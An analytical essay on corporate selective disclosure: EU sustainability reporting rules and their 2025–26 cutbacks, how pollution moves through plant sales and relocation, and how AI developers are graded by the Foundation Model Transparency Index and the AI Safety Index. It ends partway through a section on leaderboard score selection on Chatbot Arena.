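The European Union went further than GRI by making reporting compulsory. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires companies to follow the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) and to obtain outside assurance. The first reports covered 2024. EFRAG, an association that advises the European Commission on reporting, drafted the standards, which the Commission revised in 2026.

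EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), the revised general standard, limits the paper company's choices about what to report. The company's report must normally cover the same group of companies as its financial accounts, so it can't leave out the old mill. It must give the previous year's figure for every metric, and if it redefines a metric, it must recalculate the earlier figures where practicable. When deciding what to report, the company can't offset harm against good it has done. If it spills chemicals into the river and restores the banks later that year, it must judge the severity of the spill without counting the restoration.

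Each company carries out the materiality assessment that determines which topics and figures it reports. Under double materiality, a topic can be material because the company affects people or the environment, or because the topic affects the company's finances. Pollution can therefore count even if it costs the company nothing. For harm that has already happened, the company considers how serious and widespread it is and how hard it would be to reverse.

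Suppose the paper company scores its river discharges 3 out of 5 for seriousness, 2 for extent and 4 for difficulty of reversal, an average of 3. If it reports only impacts that average at least 3.5, it leaves the discharges out. If it applies the same threshold to the highest of the three scores, it includes them. The standard favours using the highest score, because any one of the three characteristics can make an impact severe, but it sets no numerical threshold and doesn't require scores. A company may even rule out a whole topic based on its industry, locations and business model, without assessing each impact, as long as the conclusion is evident.

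ING's *First CSRD disclosures a messy start* reports that the banks in its sample judged an average of 5.8 of the ten topics material, and none chose all ten. All of them included climate change, but only four included pollution and three included water. Banks discharge little themselves, so many of these omissions may be correct. But the revised standard's examples of harm connected to a company include a loan for activities that contaminate water and land, so readers need to know what a bank's loans fund to judge whether it was right to leave pollution out.

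The first reports were also long. Accountancy Europe's *ESRS sustainability statements* (2025) examined those of 52 large companies and found that they averaged 133 pages, ranging from 29 to 456. They covered between 14 and 66 disclosure requirements. ING found that differences in format, method and audit standards made the reports in its own sample hard to compare, even though the system was meant to standardise them.

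Assurance didn't prevent these differences. *Fact finding on materiality disclosures in sustainability statements* (2025), a review by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, covered 91 companies from 23 countries, and all 91 had at least limited assurance. The EU was still working on common rules for assurance providers in November 2026, according to Sustainability Online's *European Commission opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards* (2026).

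### The Omnibus revisions

In February 2025, before most companies had published their first report, the Commission proposed a package called Omnibus I to cut back the system. Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* (2026) gives the old thresholds, and Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026) gives the new ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Listed companies, and large ones that met two of three tests: assets of €25 million, turnover of €50 million, 250 employees | Only those with both more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees |
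| Mandatory data points | Those in the 2023 standards | About 61% fewer |
| Standards for particular industries | Planned | Dropped |

Greenstep, a consultancy, cites estimates that about 80% of the companies previously covered no longer have to report. The EU's Omnibus I Directive also gave companies wider rights to withhold information, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* (2026). The directive took effect in March 2026, and member states have until March 2027 to put it into national law. The revised standards came into force on 10 November 2026, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*. They apply to financial years from January 2027, though companies may use them a year early.

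The main argument for the cuts is cost. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) cites EFRAG's estimate that companies still covered will save an average of 34% of their reporting costs. Over five years the savings come to €3.7 billion, or €4.7 billion including the effects on their suppliers and other business partners. The Commission also wanted to stop the people who check the reports from inadvertently pushing companies to report more than necessary. The audit firm Forvis Mazars adds in *Navigating the revised ESRS* that the 61% figure overstates how much readers will lose, because companies only ever had to report material data points.

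Nobody has put a comparable figure on the lost information. EFRAG expected the effect on readers to be small, but its assessment was mainly qualitative and covered its own draft rather than the text the Commission adopted. The new thresholds are also based on company size, not pollution. A chemical company with €2 billion in turnover and 900 employees is exempt however much it discharges, whereas the American greenhouse gas programme selects most facilities by their emissions.

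The Commission's later changes gave companies more discretion. Managers now decide which pollutants are material based on the company's activities and industry, with official lists and thresholds as an aid. Companies must report human rights and discrimination incidents only if they are substantiated and verified, so a pending lawsuit like the one against Shell would not automatically have to be reported. IBR-IRE's *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS vs EFRAG Technical Advice* (2026), a comparison by the Belgian institute of auditors, warns that some information may arrive later or become less comparable.

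EFRAG had proposed letting companies omit information that the standards prescribe if it is immaterial. The Commission instead prohibited companies from publishing such information, with an exception for extra information that they clearly label. The rule should make reports shorter, but it also makes it harder to infer bad news from a missing figure, because the company can say that the law required the omission. By contrast, a company that withholds a figure because disclosure would seriously harm its business has to state that it has used this exemption.

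### Long reports that leave out the main harm

The selective disclosure magnitude that Marquis, Toffel and Zhou used shows how a longer report can be more misleading. Suppose the paper company has 50 relevant indicators and discloses 20 of them, which cover 40% of its environmental damage. Its score is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The next year it also discloses 25 more indicators, which cover almost none of the damage, but still leaves out its effect on the river. Its score rises to 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

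A standard metric limits selection best when a company has to report it for the whole business, whether or not it considers the metric material, and someone else has records to check it against. American utilities' emissions meet these conditions unusually well. The European standards come closest with greenhouse gases, because a company that lacks good data for part of its operations may publish a partial figure for other metrics but not for its total emissions. But the revision lets companies choose how to decide which operations to count. An oil company that owns 60% of a field run by a partner could count 60% of the field's emissions based on ownership, or none if it counts only the operations it runs.

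Metrics work less well for harm that is specific to one site or one year. Figures in tons and cubic metres would not have revealed the conflict at Yanacocha. The European standards require companies to add their own disclosures where the prescribed ones don't cover a material impact, but the company decides when that is necessary.

Industry standards could reduce companies' discretion over what to report by listing the harms that a mine or a paper mill is most likely to cause. Under GRI's version, a paper company whose industry list included water pollution would have to discuss its discharges or publicly explain why they didn't matter. A false or weak explanation would give campaigners a specific claim to challenge. The EU dropped its planned industry standards, which could have shortened reports without making it easier for companies to leave out the main harm.

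## Selling polluting plants, and other ways harm moves out of view

A reporting standard can require a paper company to include its old mill in its figures, but only while the company owns it. If the company sells the mill, its next report can show a large cut in discharges without breaking any rule. This is an example of displacement, in which a company under scrutiny moves harm, or its selective disclosure, to an owner, place or metric that the scrutiny doesn't cover.

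Suppose the company discharges 100 tons of chemicals a year, 60 of them from the old mill. It sells that mill to a private company whose only other mill discharges 30 tons, and signs a contract to keep buying the old mill's pulp.

| | Discharges before the sale | Discharges after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Listed paper company | 100 tons | 40 tons |
| Private company | 30 tons | 90 tons |
| Both | 130 tons | 130 tons |

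The listed company can truthfully announce a 60% cut in its discharges, though the river is no cleaner. If only the listed company publishes its discharges, the public also knows less than before, because the share of total discharges that is reported falls from 77% to 31%.

### Who sells and who buys

*Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) looked for this pattern in sales of polluting American plants. It matched records of 888 deals between 2000 and 2020 with the Toxics Release Inventory to follow plants' emissions after the sale.

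Duchin and colleagues measured environmental pressure on companies with an index that combined coverage by ESG raters, pension fund holdings, the politics of the area around the headquarters and recent environmental incidents. They found that a company one standard deviation higher on the index was 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant, but only 9–31% more likely to close plants or work on reducing their pollution. Pressure therefore seems to have produced some real improvement as well as sales.

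Buyers faced less pressure than sellers. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be private, 4.7 points less likely to have an ESG rating and 5.4 points more likely to have their headquarters in a Republican county. These gaps are modest, so many plants must have gone to companies much like the sellers.

Pollution at the plants did not fall after the sale, compared with plants that kept their owners. The new owners also did no more than the old ones to prevent or treat pollution. In an earlier manuscript, Duchin and colleagues checked whether pollution had fallen elsewhere, for example because sellers kept the plants they knew how to clean up. They found no decline at the sellers' remaining plants or at the buyers' other plants. The plants that were sold survived as long as similar ones, which suggests that the sellers were not getting rid of obsolete plants.

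According to the manuscript, the tests could detect a change of about 2–3% of a standard deviation. The standard deviation is large, though, because a few plants release far more than the rest. The average release of one chemical from one plant was 16,893 pounds a year, and the median was 483. A standard deviation can't be smaller than the gap between the average and the median, so even 2% of it is at least 328 pounds. The tests could therefore have missed a large proportional cut at a small plant, though probably not a large cut in total pollution. Plants also report their own releases, so if private owners report less carefully, actual pollution may even have risen after the sales.

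### What the sellers gained

The manuscript calculated each company's environmental rating by subtracting the number of concerns KLD recorded from the number of strengths. Selling a polluting plant raised the seller's rating by about 0.22 on average, equivalent to roughly one seller in five gaining a strength or losing a concern. This is a 160% increase, but the percentage is large because the average rating was only 0.15.

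The chance that the EPA would take enforcement action against a seller fell by about 5 percentage points, from an average of 7%. Some of this drop is automatic, since the seller is no longer responsible for how the plant runs. But companies that sold assets outside the toxics inventory had no similar change in enforcement or ratings.

After selling a plant, companies were also about 12 percentage points more likely to mention an environmental improvement in presentations to investors, compared with an average of 66%. Duchin and colleagues measured this by training a language model to classify managers' statements. The pattern comes close to selective disclosure, although the classification doesn't show whether managers also explained what had happened to the plant.

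Many sellers had business ties with the buyers. For each deal, the researchers compared the real buyer with five other companies from the same industry that had been buying assets. A company that already supplied the seller, bought from it or shared a joint venture with it was about 34 percentage points more likely to be the real buyer. In 2015, for example, Goodyear sold a North American tyre business to Sumitomo Rubber, its joint venture partner. The researchers found no such pattern in sales of non-polluting assets, so partners' knowledge of the plants may not fully explain the result.

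Xu told Moist (2025), in *The Pollution Shell Game*, that the sales are legal and called them a "cosmetic" redrawing of the company's boundary. She and her co-authors want regulators and raters to count pollution from suppliers and partners too. The listed paper company would then have to include the discharges from making the pulp it still buys. It could leave them out if it stopped buying the pulp, even if the mill kept producing it for other customers.

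Companies can also move plants out of view by selling them to owners abroad. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Berg, Ma and Streitz, 2024) estimates that sales after the Paris climate agreement moved assets emitting 369 million tons of greenhouse gases to new owners, with ownership shifting from Europe to the rest of the world.

### When pressure on one task draws effort from another

A company can also improve a measured figure by neglecting something nobody measures. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained when this happens. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

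In the model, someone divides effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The reward for each unit of the measured task is α. People do some of the unmeasured task without a reward, because they take some pleasure in the work or care about the result. What happens to the unmeasured task when α rises depends on C₁₂, which is how much harder an extra unit of one task becomes when the person does more of the other:

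change in t₂ per unit of α = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the person does more of it. The denominator is always positive, so effort on the unmeasured task falls if C₁₂ is positive (the tasks are substitutes) and rises if C₁₂ is negative (the tasks are complements).

For the paper company, the measured task could be cutting carbon emissions and the unmeasured one cutting discharges into the river. If the same few engineers do both, the tasks are substitutes. If a new boiler or better meters would help with both, they are complements. A simple cost function shows the difference:

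C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁·t₂ − t₁ − t₂

Here k is the same as C₁₂, and the last two terms are the benefit the company gets from each task without any outside reward.

| k | Effort on carbon and river, no reward | Effort on carbon and river, reward of 0.5 for carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.33 and 0.33 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 |
| −0.5 (complements) | 2 and 2 | 2.67 and 2.33 |

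Carbon effort rises by 0.67 in both the first and last rows. Half of the increase in the first row is effort shifted away from the river, whereas in the last row effort on the river also rises, by 0.33.

Suppose the carbon measurements are perfectly accurate and a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the public. The best reward for carbon is then 1 − k, which is 0.5 with substitutes, half of what the effort is worth, and 1.5 with complements. Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best reward is zero. A homeowner who wants careful work, which is hard to measure, may do better not to offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time.

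Selling a mill doesn't quite fit this explanation, because the sale doesn't divert effort from protecting the river. It is closer to a case Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote, where the person being paid manipulates the measure itself.

### Shifts between places and topics

The clearest evidence of harm moving between places comes from California's carbon market, which since 2013 has made large emitters pay for part of their greenhouse gas emissions. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2021) studied 2,806 industrial plants belonging to 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. It used financial data from before 2009 to separate companies that would find it hard to raise money from the rest.

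The financially constrained companies cut emissions at their California plants by 33% relative to plants elsewhere. But emissions at their plants in other states rose by 29% relative to plants whose owners had no plants in California. Companies with easier access to money made no clear change in either place.

Bartram and colleagues attribute the difference to financial constraints. Production in California was still profitable, so a company that could finance all its plants had no reason to move. A financially constrained company had to choose between plants, and it often had spare capacity in other states. Such companies' total emissions rose by as much as 21%. Total emissions could rise because many companies emit much more outside California than in it. For example, a company that emitted 1 million tons in California and 3 million elsewhere would cut 0.33 million tons in California and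 add 0.87 million elsewhere.

Only 70 of the 511 companies had plants both in California and elsewhere, so the size of these effects depends on a small group. The companies were also responding to a carbon price rather than to outside scrutiny. Their plants in every state already had to report emissions to the EPA, so publishing the figures did not stop the shift.

Disclosure rules can have a similar effect when they exempt small plants. Yang and colleagues found that emission rates fell by 7% at power plants covered by the EPA's programme but rose by 25–56% at exempt plants belonging to the same owners. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) describes the rise as only partly offsetting the cut. A larger percentage rise at a small plant can still add fewer tons than a large plant saves. With output unchanged, a 7% cut at a plant emitting 1 million tons saves 70,000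 tons, while a 56% rise at one emitting 15,000 tons adds 8,400.

*The Unintended Consequences of Coal-fired Power Plant Closures* (Fan, Gao and Tang, 2023) used satellite data to study closures in China. Sulphur dioxide was 2.5% lower around the closed plants but 1.9% higher around plants that stayed open. Air quality therefore improved for some people at the expense of others.

Companies can also shift their efforts from one topic to another. In 2016 China's securities regulator told listed companies to disclose in their annual reports what they gave to a national campaign against poverty. Some also had to publish the figures in their social responsibility reports, where they were harder to overlook. *The Externalities of ESG Disclosure* (Jiang, Kang and Liang, 2024) compared this second group with the other companies in a sample of 2,376. On average, the second group gave about $500,000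 more than the others and released 5,258 more tons of pollutants.

Total capital spending did not change, so Jiang and colleagues concluded that companies had moved money from pollution control to donations. This may not fully explain the extra pollution, because they estimated that avoiding it would have cost $0.68–2.05 million, more than the extra donations. They also found that newspapers and city governments began to focus more on poverty and less on the environment, so companies may have had less to fear from polluting.

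Shifts to substances that are on no reporting list are much harder to study, because there are usually no records of those substances. But companies can favour some substances over others even within a list. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that large companies reduced their total toxic emissions but not the most harmful ones.

### When pressure on one problem helps with others

Naaraayanan and colleagues found that when activist investors targeted companies, the companies' cancer-causing pollution, toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions all fell. Those companies increased their spending to make the cuts, whereas the Chinese companies seem to have reallocated a fixed budget.

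In the study by Yang and colleagues, power plants covered by the reporting programme had 55% higher odds of changing their main fuel after 2010 than plants it did not cover. Replacing coal with gas reduces carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide and mercury together. Gas became cheap in the same years, which may explain part of the change.

*Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, by Tan, Luo and Su, found that mandatory disclosure reduced emissions from companies' supply chains as well as from their own operations and the energy they bought. If companies had simply passed their dirtiest work to suppliers, supply-chain emissions should have risen. This evidence is weaker than measurements at a plant, because supply-chain figures often rely on estimates.

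Whether outside pressure reduces harm or only moves it seems to depend largely on a company's finances and alternatives. A company that can afford new equipment may clean up several problems at once, while one short of money is more likely to shift the harm, as in California and China, where the extra pollution came mainly from financially constrained companies. To shift harm, a company also needs somewhere to put it, such as a plant with spare capacity in another state or a buyer under less pressure.

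Close oversight probably matters too. Duchin and colleagues found that companies with complex structures and dispersed ownership were more likely to respond to pressure by selling plants. Activist investors, by contrast, could see whether a company met their specific demands.

### How to detect displacement

A study has to measure harm wherever it might have moved, and choose a comparison group that displacement hasn't affected. Suppose a company owns one plant that must disclose its emissions and a smaller one that is exempt. After the disclosure rule begins, the first plant's emissions fall from 100,000 to 90,000 tons and the second plant's rise from 20,000 to 24,000. Emissions at unaffected companies' plants stay the same.

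| What the researcher measures | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| The covered plant, compared with unaffected companies' plants | Cut of 10% |
| The covered plant, compared with the same owner's exempt plant | Cut of 30 percentage points |
| Both of the company's plants, compared with unaffected companies' plants | Cut of 5% |

Only the last method gives the real reduction. The first overstates it because the researcher ignores the exempt plant. The second overstates it even more because it treats the extra 4,000 tons as what would have happened without the rule. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) analyses this problem for comparisons of changes over time. If the exempt plant had instead copied the covered plant's improvements, comparing the two would have understated the benefit.

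It can be hard to find comparison plants that a policy has not affected. According to *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026), researchers who exclude too few plants from the comparison group will keep some that have received displaced production, but excluding too many leaves too few similar plants to compare. *Three's a crowd* (2026) reports that studies using a more elaborate version of this method often mention such spillovers only briefly, if at all.

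Plant sales are a problem for any study that measures emissions by company, as the studies of KLD's ratings did. Sharkey and Bromley controlled for the number of plants each company owned, but that number doesn't change when a company sells a dirty plant and buys a clean one. Duchin and colleagues avoided the problem by tracking individual plants and checking the buyer's and seller's other plants.

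Companies might also shift pollution to other times by running a plant more cleanly while visitors are there. Annual totals wouldn't show this. *Seeing Is Not Believing* looks for it in China, where listed companies must disclose the dates of investors' site visits within two trading days, by comparing those dates with satellite data on air pollution around manufacturers' plants. The satellite data can show daily changes and don't depend on the companies' own reports.

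## Two indexes that grade AI developers

Like the companies KLD rated, most of the leading AI developers now receive public grades from outsiders, in two indexes. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much a developer discloses about its main foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, produces the AI Safety Index, which grades safety practices as well as openness.

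### One point for each disclosure

The transparency index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. They cover what goes into a model (data, labour and computing power), the model itself (its abilities, risks and safeguards) and what happens after its release, such as how the developer enforces its rules for users. Two researchers score each company independently, then discuss any disagreements. The company then sees its scores and can contest them or release more information to earn extra points.

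| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The 2025 edition seems to be the latest, as no 2026 edition had appeared by early December.

The 2024 edition kept the indicators and standards of the first but asked companies to write their own reports. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells language models to businesses, published its first model card for Jurassic-2 and disclosed the carbon emissions from training it. Its score rose from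 25 to 75. OpenAI gained one point because its only change was to explain that it had withdrawn an inaccurate tool for detecting AI-written text, which implied that the company couldn't detect text from GPT-4.

Much of the new information was easy to give. The largest share concerned the people who produce or label training data, and several companies said they didn't use any such workers. Fewer developers answered harder questions. Of the 14 developers, 12 described their models' risks, but only five reported evaluating unintentional harm and four intentional harm.

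The gap was still there a year later. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 of 13 companies published capability tests of their models, but only four published risk evaluations at release. That looks like selective disclosure, although some of the other nine may have had no results to withhold.

### How much of the 2025 fall was real

The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, but the companies, the indicators and the method had all changed. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions.

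| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |

The average for these nine companies fell by only 6 points, from 55 to 49. Seven of them scored lower than in 2024, but large gains at IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, kept the average from falling further. The other 11 points of the overall drop come from the change in which companies were graded. Five that had averaged about 63 dropped out, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22.

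Some companies would have lost points in 2025 even if they had disclosed the same things as in 2024, because the indicators changed. The researchers kept nine indicators, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, and they deliberately made several stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

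Companies were also less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. The researchers compiled reports for six other companies from public sources, with some help from an AI agent. Those six averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for the companies that wrote their own.

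Only a company can reveal facts it has never published, such as how it organises its staff, so a company that stops writing its own report will probably lose points. The companies that didn't write reports also seem to have been less open in general. On six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the model's weights are public, they averaged 3.5 points and the others 4.6. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.)

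Mistral's fall of 37 points has several of these causes. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its main model changed from one with public weights to one with closed weights. The switch to closed weights made its main model less open, but the score can't show how much of the fall this caused.

Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports in both years, and those reports show where they lost some of their points. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. Its GPT-4 system card explained how it detected and banned people who misused the model, but the card for the later o3 model gave much less detail. Meta disclosed that it trained Llama 2 on 16,000 chips. For Llama 4, it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use but not the number of chips, and it published no technical report.

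AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the computing power, energy and carbon emissions that training required. The 2024 edition of the index had prompted it to publish the carbon figure, 200–300 tons, for the first time. A year later, for its newer model Jamba, it instead referred readers to its computing providers' sustainability programmes.

### Why the largest developers score alike

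Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. In 2025 they scored between 31 and 46, well below the top three companies and well above the bottom three. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

The scores fit this explanation, but they also fit others. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, not far from Meta, though neither joined the forum or wrote reports, so a company can get a middle score without aiming for one. Similar totals can also come from different answers. Amazon and Google are two points apart but differ on 18 indicators, and Meta differs from each of the other four on at least 32. The researchers considered whether the forum coordinates its members' disclosures but knew of no evidence that it does.

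A simpler explanation is that these companies keep the same kinds of secrets and write the same kinds of policies. Anthropic earned at most 3 of the 34 points for what goes into a model, but every point for its acceptable use policy. A large company needs such a policy anyway, for its customers and lawyers. Disclosing details of data and computing power could help a competitor or someone suing over copyright. Google told the researchers that its computing figures might reveal its methods to competitors, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding information on 27 indicators.

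This is the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model, and it should be highest for the most advanced AI models. The companies thought to use the most computing power were indeed the most secretive about it. IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model, but it estimated that the model cost about $10 million to build, so competitors probably had less to learn from it.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes the index's scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. The wide range of scores supports this explanation, but the explanation doesn't show why five companies would choose much the same level of transparency. Five companies are too few to show whether rank, secrecy or something else they share is responsible for the similarity.

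### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades.

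The area called existential safety covers whether a company is prepared for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B− | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | D | Yes |
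| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | – | F | D− | F | No |

Every company got a higher grade for information sharing than for existential safety. Developers may be more willing to talk about risk than to prepare for it, and some of the reviewers' comments support this. They wrote that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" and earned their slightly higher grades through research and support for outside researchers. But the reviewers may also have set a higher standard for existential safety, because a plan has to work against systems that nobody has built yet.

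The information-sharing grade is also a poor measure of disclosure. Of its ten indicators, five record whether a company joined voluntary schemes, answered the institute's survey or endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Another covers its position on AI laws. Only two cover whether it published specific technical documents (the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how they should behave). A company could get a good grade while leaving its worst test results out of its system cards.

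Score changes between editions are easier to interpret than in the transparency index, because 35 of the 37 indicators carried over and the panel changed little. But the letter grades exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's average of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 it needed to keep its C+, and Anthropic's 2.66 was just below a B−.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. It had answered the survey in earlier editions but not this time, so part of its fall may reflect less openness. Reviewers also cited reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of children, and a new indicator on serious incidents gave them another reason to mark the company down.

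### Whether grading changed anything

The indexes most clearly affect disclosure while they are being compiled. In 2024 every developer published something new in response to the researchers' request. In 2025 scores rose by almost 10 points on average after companies saw their initial results, although part of the increase came from clarifying facts that were already public.

Wan and colleagues also credit their index with some new disclosures about how companies protect model weights from theft. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their weights, and found that 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly.

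Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. Of the companies that didn't take part in 2025, one said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers that year all sell mainly to businesses.

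It is harder to show that a grade changes what a company does afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues describe an audit of face recognition systems that found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. A year later, these differences had shrunk considerably in the three audited systems but were still large in two unaudited ones. Of the 14 developers in the 2024 transparency index, the eight that had also been scored in 2023 scored only about one point more than the six that had not. The first round of grading therefore seems to have given companies little lasting advantage, but this doesn't show that the index was ineffective, because all 14 had just received the same invitation to release information.

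Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, makes a stronger claim for its index. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he said it was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and noted that more than half of the companies had answered the survey. But the number of companies answering has not grown lately. Five of eight answered the previous survey, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), and five of nine answered in 2026. In the coverage of either index, no company has said that a grade led it to change a safety practice.

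The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. All four answered its survey, and Anthropic still came first with the same C+ as before. Repeated grading has not stopped these companies from weakening or dropping their pledges, though they might have retreated further without it.

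Neither index has a good comparison group. When KLD expanded its ratings, researchers could compare newly rated companies with many unrated ones. The AI indexes cover almost every frontier developer, and the companies outside them are less prominent or have refused to take part. New laws were also introduced in the same years. Meta improved its safety framework after a low grade, but European and American compliance deadlines were also approaching. With so few companies, a single change of management or lawsuit can look like a trend.

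### What the scores reward

Every indicator in the transparency index is worth one point, so a company can make up for withholding its risk evaluations by publishing an organisation chart. The absolute disclosure ratio for pollution has the same weakness. Nobody has estimated the damage from different AI risks well enough to supply better weights. A company also earns the same point whether the results it discloses are reassuring or alarming. That is reasonable in a measure of transparency, but readers can infer little about the safety of IBM's model from its score of 95.

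The index can also reward paperwork. In the first two editions, a company could earn points by stating explicitly that it didn't share certain information. In 2025, it could earn a point by saying it lacked a figure and naming who had it. Such statements tell readers something, as do the reasons GRI requires for omitted figures, but writing one is much easier than obtaining the figure. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that companies could game the index and, in 2024, could have chosen their most transparent model for scoring.

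Reviewers for the AI Safety Index can give a serious failing the weight it deserves, but readers can't see how they weighed it. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a D or whether it is an average of high and low grades. The institute also admits that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. The two indexes put the eight companies they share in a similar order (the rank correlation is about 0.79), perhaps partly because both depend heavily on what companies publish.

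Another concern is that the index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for stricter AI rules. The index counts endorsement of the institute's statement on superintelligence as a form of information sharing, so a developer that opposes the ban proposed in the statement can lose marks for saying so. Axios notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI. The institute publishes the evidence it gives the panel, which lets readers challenge a grade even though they can't see how each reviewer reached it.

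Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies with open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That criticism is fair for one indicator, which covers whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company can hardly prevent this once it has published the weights. But it can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had published neither.

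## Which evaluation results AI developers publish, and when

The two indexes record whether a developer published a test result, but not how many other results it could have chosen from. Outsiders rarely know that number, but on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, researchers could count some of the developers' unannounced tests.

### The best of many scores

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. Its operator, LMArena (now called Arena), also lets developers test unreleased models anonymously and see the scores privately.

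Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected votes from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 private versions of Meta's models in the run-up to Llama 4's launch, and 16 more on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main ranking. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they could count the unpublished results but couldn't show that those results were worse than the published ones.

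Publishing only the best score exaggerates quality even when every version is identical, because each score depends partly on luck. Suppose a model's true score is 1200, and each test is equally likely to score it 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A developer that tests it once gets 1200 on average. If the developer tests two copies and publishes the better score, it publishes 1190 when both tests come out low, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1210 otherwise. The average published score is therefore ¾ × 1210 + ¼ × 1190 = 1205.

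More tests increase the bias. The next table assumes that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what the margins of error in Singh and colleagues' experiment imply.

| Identical copies tested | Average exaggeration in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

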